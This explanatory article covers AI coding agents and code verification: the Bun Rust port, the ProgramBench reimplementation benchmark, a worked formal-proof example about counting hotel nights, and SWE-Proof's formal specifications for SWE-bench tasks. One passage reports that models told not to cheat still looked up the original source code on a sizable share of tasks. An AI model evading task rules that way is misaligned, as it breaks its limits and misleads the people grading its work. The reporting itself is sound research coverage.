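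After the merge, Bun's team went through 11 rounds of automated security review and fixed what they found. A fuzzer has also run Bun's parsers about 100 billion times and led to around 15 fixes. A test suite with over a million checks had missed these security and parsing faults. Sumner doesn't say how many were new and how many the port had inherited, so they don't show that the rewrite made Bun less secure. The new version is 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks, whereas speed was a problem for the C compiler.

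Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and according to Sumner barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his own copy of Claude Code contained Bun 1.4.0, which was then available to other users only as a preview. Claude Code is one program and probably uses only part of what Bun can do, so a month in which few people noticed the change is weak evidence that the rest of Bun works.

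### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

The agents that ported Bun had the old source code and could see every test result. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents have neither. An agent receives a working program and its user documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original any number of times, but it can't read the original's code, use the internet or see the tests used to grade its work.

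The benchmark has 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the language PHP. Another agent wrote the hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, by trying inputs on each original program and recording what happened. These tests run an average of 79.7% of the lines of code, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests in a sample of 100 projects.

None of the nine models in the study, published in May 2026, produced a program that passed every test. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The agents could run the original program on any input, but they had to think of the input first. In 98.1% of runs they chose to stop before running out of time or steps. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands and wrote almost all its code in one of them.

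When agents get a detailed specification of these programs instead, as in TestSuiteBench, the best write applications that pass over 90% of the tests on average. Newer models account for some of the difference, and the two benchmarks report different measures. Still, finding out what a program must do seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

An existing program also offers an easier way to cheat. When Yang and colleagues gave four of the models internet access and told them not to cheat, judges flagged three of them on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. (The judges were language models too, and they disagreed about many of the runs.)

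The hidden tests don't measure speed or memory, so a rewrite could be many times slower than the original and still pass. Some tests were also too strict, although Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks for output that depends on the original's inner workings and found no test that required it. TestSuiteBench inherited its tests for exact crash positions from this benchmark, and a rewrite could pass such a test only by printing line numbers from the original's code.

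### From test cases to a proof

A reference program gives the expected output for one input at a time, so someone still has to choose which inputs to try. Formal verification covers all the inputs at once. It requires a specification in mathematical language and a proof that the program meets it, and a computer checks every step of the proof.

The hotel's function is small enough to show how this works. Number the days of the calendar and write $D(x)$ for the number of day $x$. The specification says that for every arrival $a$ and every later departure $d$,

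$$\text{nights}(a, d) = D(d) - D(a)$$

The program computes

$$\left\lfloor \frac{m(d) - m(a)}{86400} \right\rfloor$$

where $m(x)$ is the time in seconds at which day $x$ begins. The code behind $m$ belongs to a date library that nobody is verifying, so the proof needs an assumption about what it returns. Such an assumption is called an axiom. Suppose the programmer writes the axiom

$$m(x) = 86400\,D(x) + k$$

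for some constant $k$, which says that every day has 86,400 seconds. The constant cancels, and the proof takes one line:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{m(d) - m(a)}{86400} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{86400\,\bigl(D(d) - D(a)\bigr)}{86400} \right\rfloor = D(d) - D(a)$$

Every step of the proof is valid, and the result covers every pair of dates without any test cases. The guest who arrives on 29 March still pays nothing, because the axiom holds on a server set to universal time but not in Central Europe. If the programmer had written an accurate axiom, the proof would have failed at that date and exposed the fault.

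The specification is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover day guests. If the programmer extended the formula to them, it would give 0, and a correct proof would guarantee that they pay nothing, whether or not the manager wants that.

### What SWE-Proof verifies

Researchers have mostly applied formal verification to small exercises that come with a specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applies it to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which have no such specification.

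One report concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The axis of one kind of histogram didn't stretch to fit the data, so part of the chart was cut off. The library had calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points, which could leave out a point at the edge.

The specification says what the right limits are. For a non-empty set of points $V$, the result must be four numbers such that

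$$x_{\min} \le v_x \le x_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad y_{\min} \le v_y \le y_{\max} \quad\text{for every } v \in V$$

and at least one point must lie on each of the four sides. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1). If the simplification drops the middle one, the box reaches only to a height of 1, and the inequality fails for the dropped point. A box that reaches to a height of 100 satisfies the inequalities, but no point touches its top, so the specification rejects it too. Only the box from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 5 is left.

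The repaired code calls an existing function that can either simplify the points or keep them all. Verifying that function and everything it calls would be impractical, so an axiom states that in keep-all mode the function returns exactly the original points in order. The new code goes through the points one by one and widens the box whenever a point falls outside it. One can prove this code correct by showing that the box fits tightly around the points seen so far, and that this stays true after each new point.

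Ma and colleagues used three verification tools. With Lean, an agent writes the proof and Lean checks it. Nagini and Velvet pass the problem to a solver that searches for a proof automatically, which is faster but provides no fallback if the solver runs out of time.

A pipeline of agents wrote the specifications and axioms from the developers' fix and the hidden tests. The pipeline accepted a task only if a correct version of the code passed verification, while the old, buggy version and most mutants of the correct version failed. Other agents then tried to find flaws in the result, for example by looking for a wrong program that the specification would accept.

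The claim is that if a program verifies, the matching patch will pass the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues are clear that this claim is not itself a proof, and they name three places where no formal guarantee is possible:

- **From intent to specification.** Nothing can prove that a formula says what the person who reported the bug meant.
- **From axiom to existing code.** The real function may not behave as the axiom says.
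- **From verified program to patch.** The verified program is in the verifier's language, while the project runs ordinary Python.

The last two can differ, as in the matplotlib example. Its Lean version uses exact fractions, but chart coordinates in Python are usually floating-point numbers, which include a special "not a number" value that has no equivalent fraction.

The pipeline uses testing to check the second and third boundaries. It searches for counterexamples to each axiom with random and hand-picked inputs. It also compares the verified program with the repaired project on at least 100,000 generated inputs. If the generator drew these inputs independently and the two programs agreed on all of them, the $3/N$ rule would put disagreement below 0.003% on inputs of that kind. With Lean and Velvet, the comparison runs an agent's Python translation of the verified program, and the paper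 calls this translation the weakest link. Although the proof covers every input, its connection to the code that users run still depends on a sample.

### How much a correct specification helps

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the 500 tasks by the usual hidden tests. Agents then wrote new tests for each passing patch and overturned the patch if it failed a test that the developers' fix passed. After this audit, only 58.2% of tasks still counted as resolved. The agents overturned about 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. The paper reports this share as 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 tasks.

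That is well above the 19.8% for SWE-ABS, though this audit counted any difference from the developers' fix. The many undecided cases in the PatchDiff audit suggest that some differences may not matter.

Ma and colleagues next gave the same model different kinds of help.

| What the agent had besides the issue and the code | Tasks resolved by the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
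| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover the three verification tools. A correct formal specification raised the average to 95.1%, about 50 more tasks than with no help. A specification also shows which functions need work. That information alone raised the average by 3.2 points, leaving 6.9 points for the rest of the specification's content.

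Some of those 6.9 points probably come from requirements that the issue never stated. With a correct specification, the agent failed only about 24 tasks, so it must have passed at least 58 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI judged flawed. The pipeline screened out specifications that revealed names or file paths from the fix, but a specification that guarantees code will pass the hidden tests must still describe the behaviour those tests require.

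The specification in structured English gave the highest score on the hidden tests, but the score fell to 80.0% when the same kind of audit examined those patches. With a formal specification, requiring the agent's program to pass verification as well lowered the score by only 0.9 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that the hidden tests leave. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the audit compared patches with the developers' fix on any input an agent could think of, whereas verification compares a program with its specification. A verified patch could still differ from the developers' fix in ways the specification doesn't cover.

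### When the agent writes the specification

An agent that wrote its own specification did no better than one with no help. Requiring verification as well lowered the average score by only 0.1 points, so the agents could nearly always prove that their programs met their own specifications.

The specifications were the weak part. In a separate test, the agent had to write a specification for each issue and a program that verified against it, and three auditing agents looked for faults. On average, 56% of the specifications passed, with 46.0% for Nagini and about 60% for the other two tools. (The auditors were language models, so their verdicts are evidence and not proof.)

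The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only some of the behaviour the issue called for. About 13% of specifications would reject correct code. Errors in the axioms were rare, as were specifications that would accept a buggy version of a function they covered.

Suppose the hotel reports that both the bill and the confirmation email give the wrong number of nights, and each uses its own function to count them. An agent could specify the billing function perfectly, repair it and prove it correct for every pair of dates. The email would still be wrong, and the proof would still succeed, because the specification covers only the billing function.

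In the runs where the agent also wrote a patch, its specification failed the audit on 92.3% of unresolved tasks and 50.5% of resolved ones. Some issues may be harder both to specify and to fix, so this doesn't show that bad specifications caused the failures. For about half of the successful patches, a team could not have relied on the proof even though the code was right, because the auditors rejected the specification.

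Some requirements don't fit this kind of specification. When Ma and colleagues applied their pipeline to the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, it succeeded with all three tools on 242. In 22 of the other 24, the developers' patch changed nothing that a statement about inputs and results could describe. Most of these patches only renamed or moved code.
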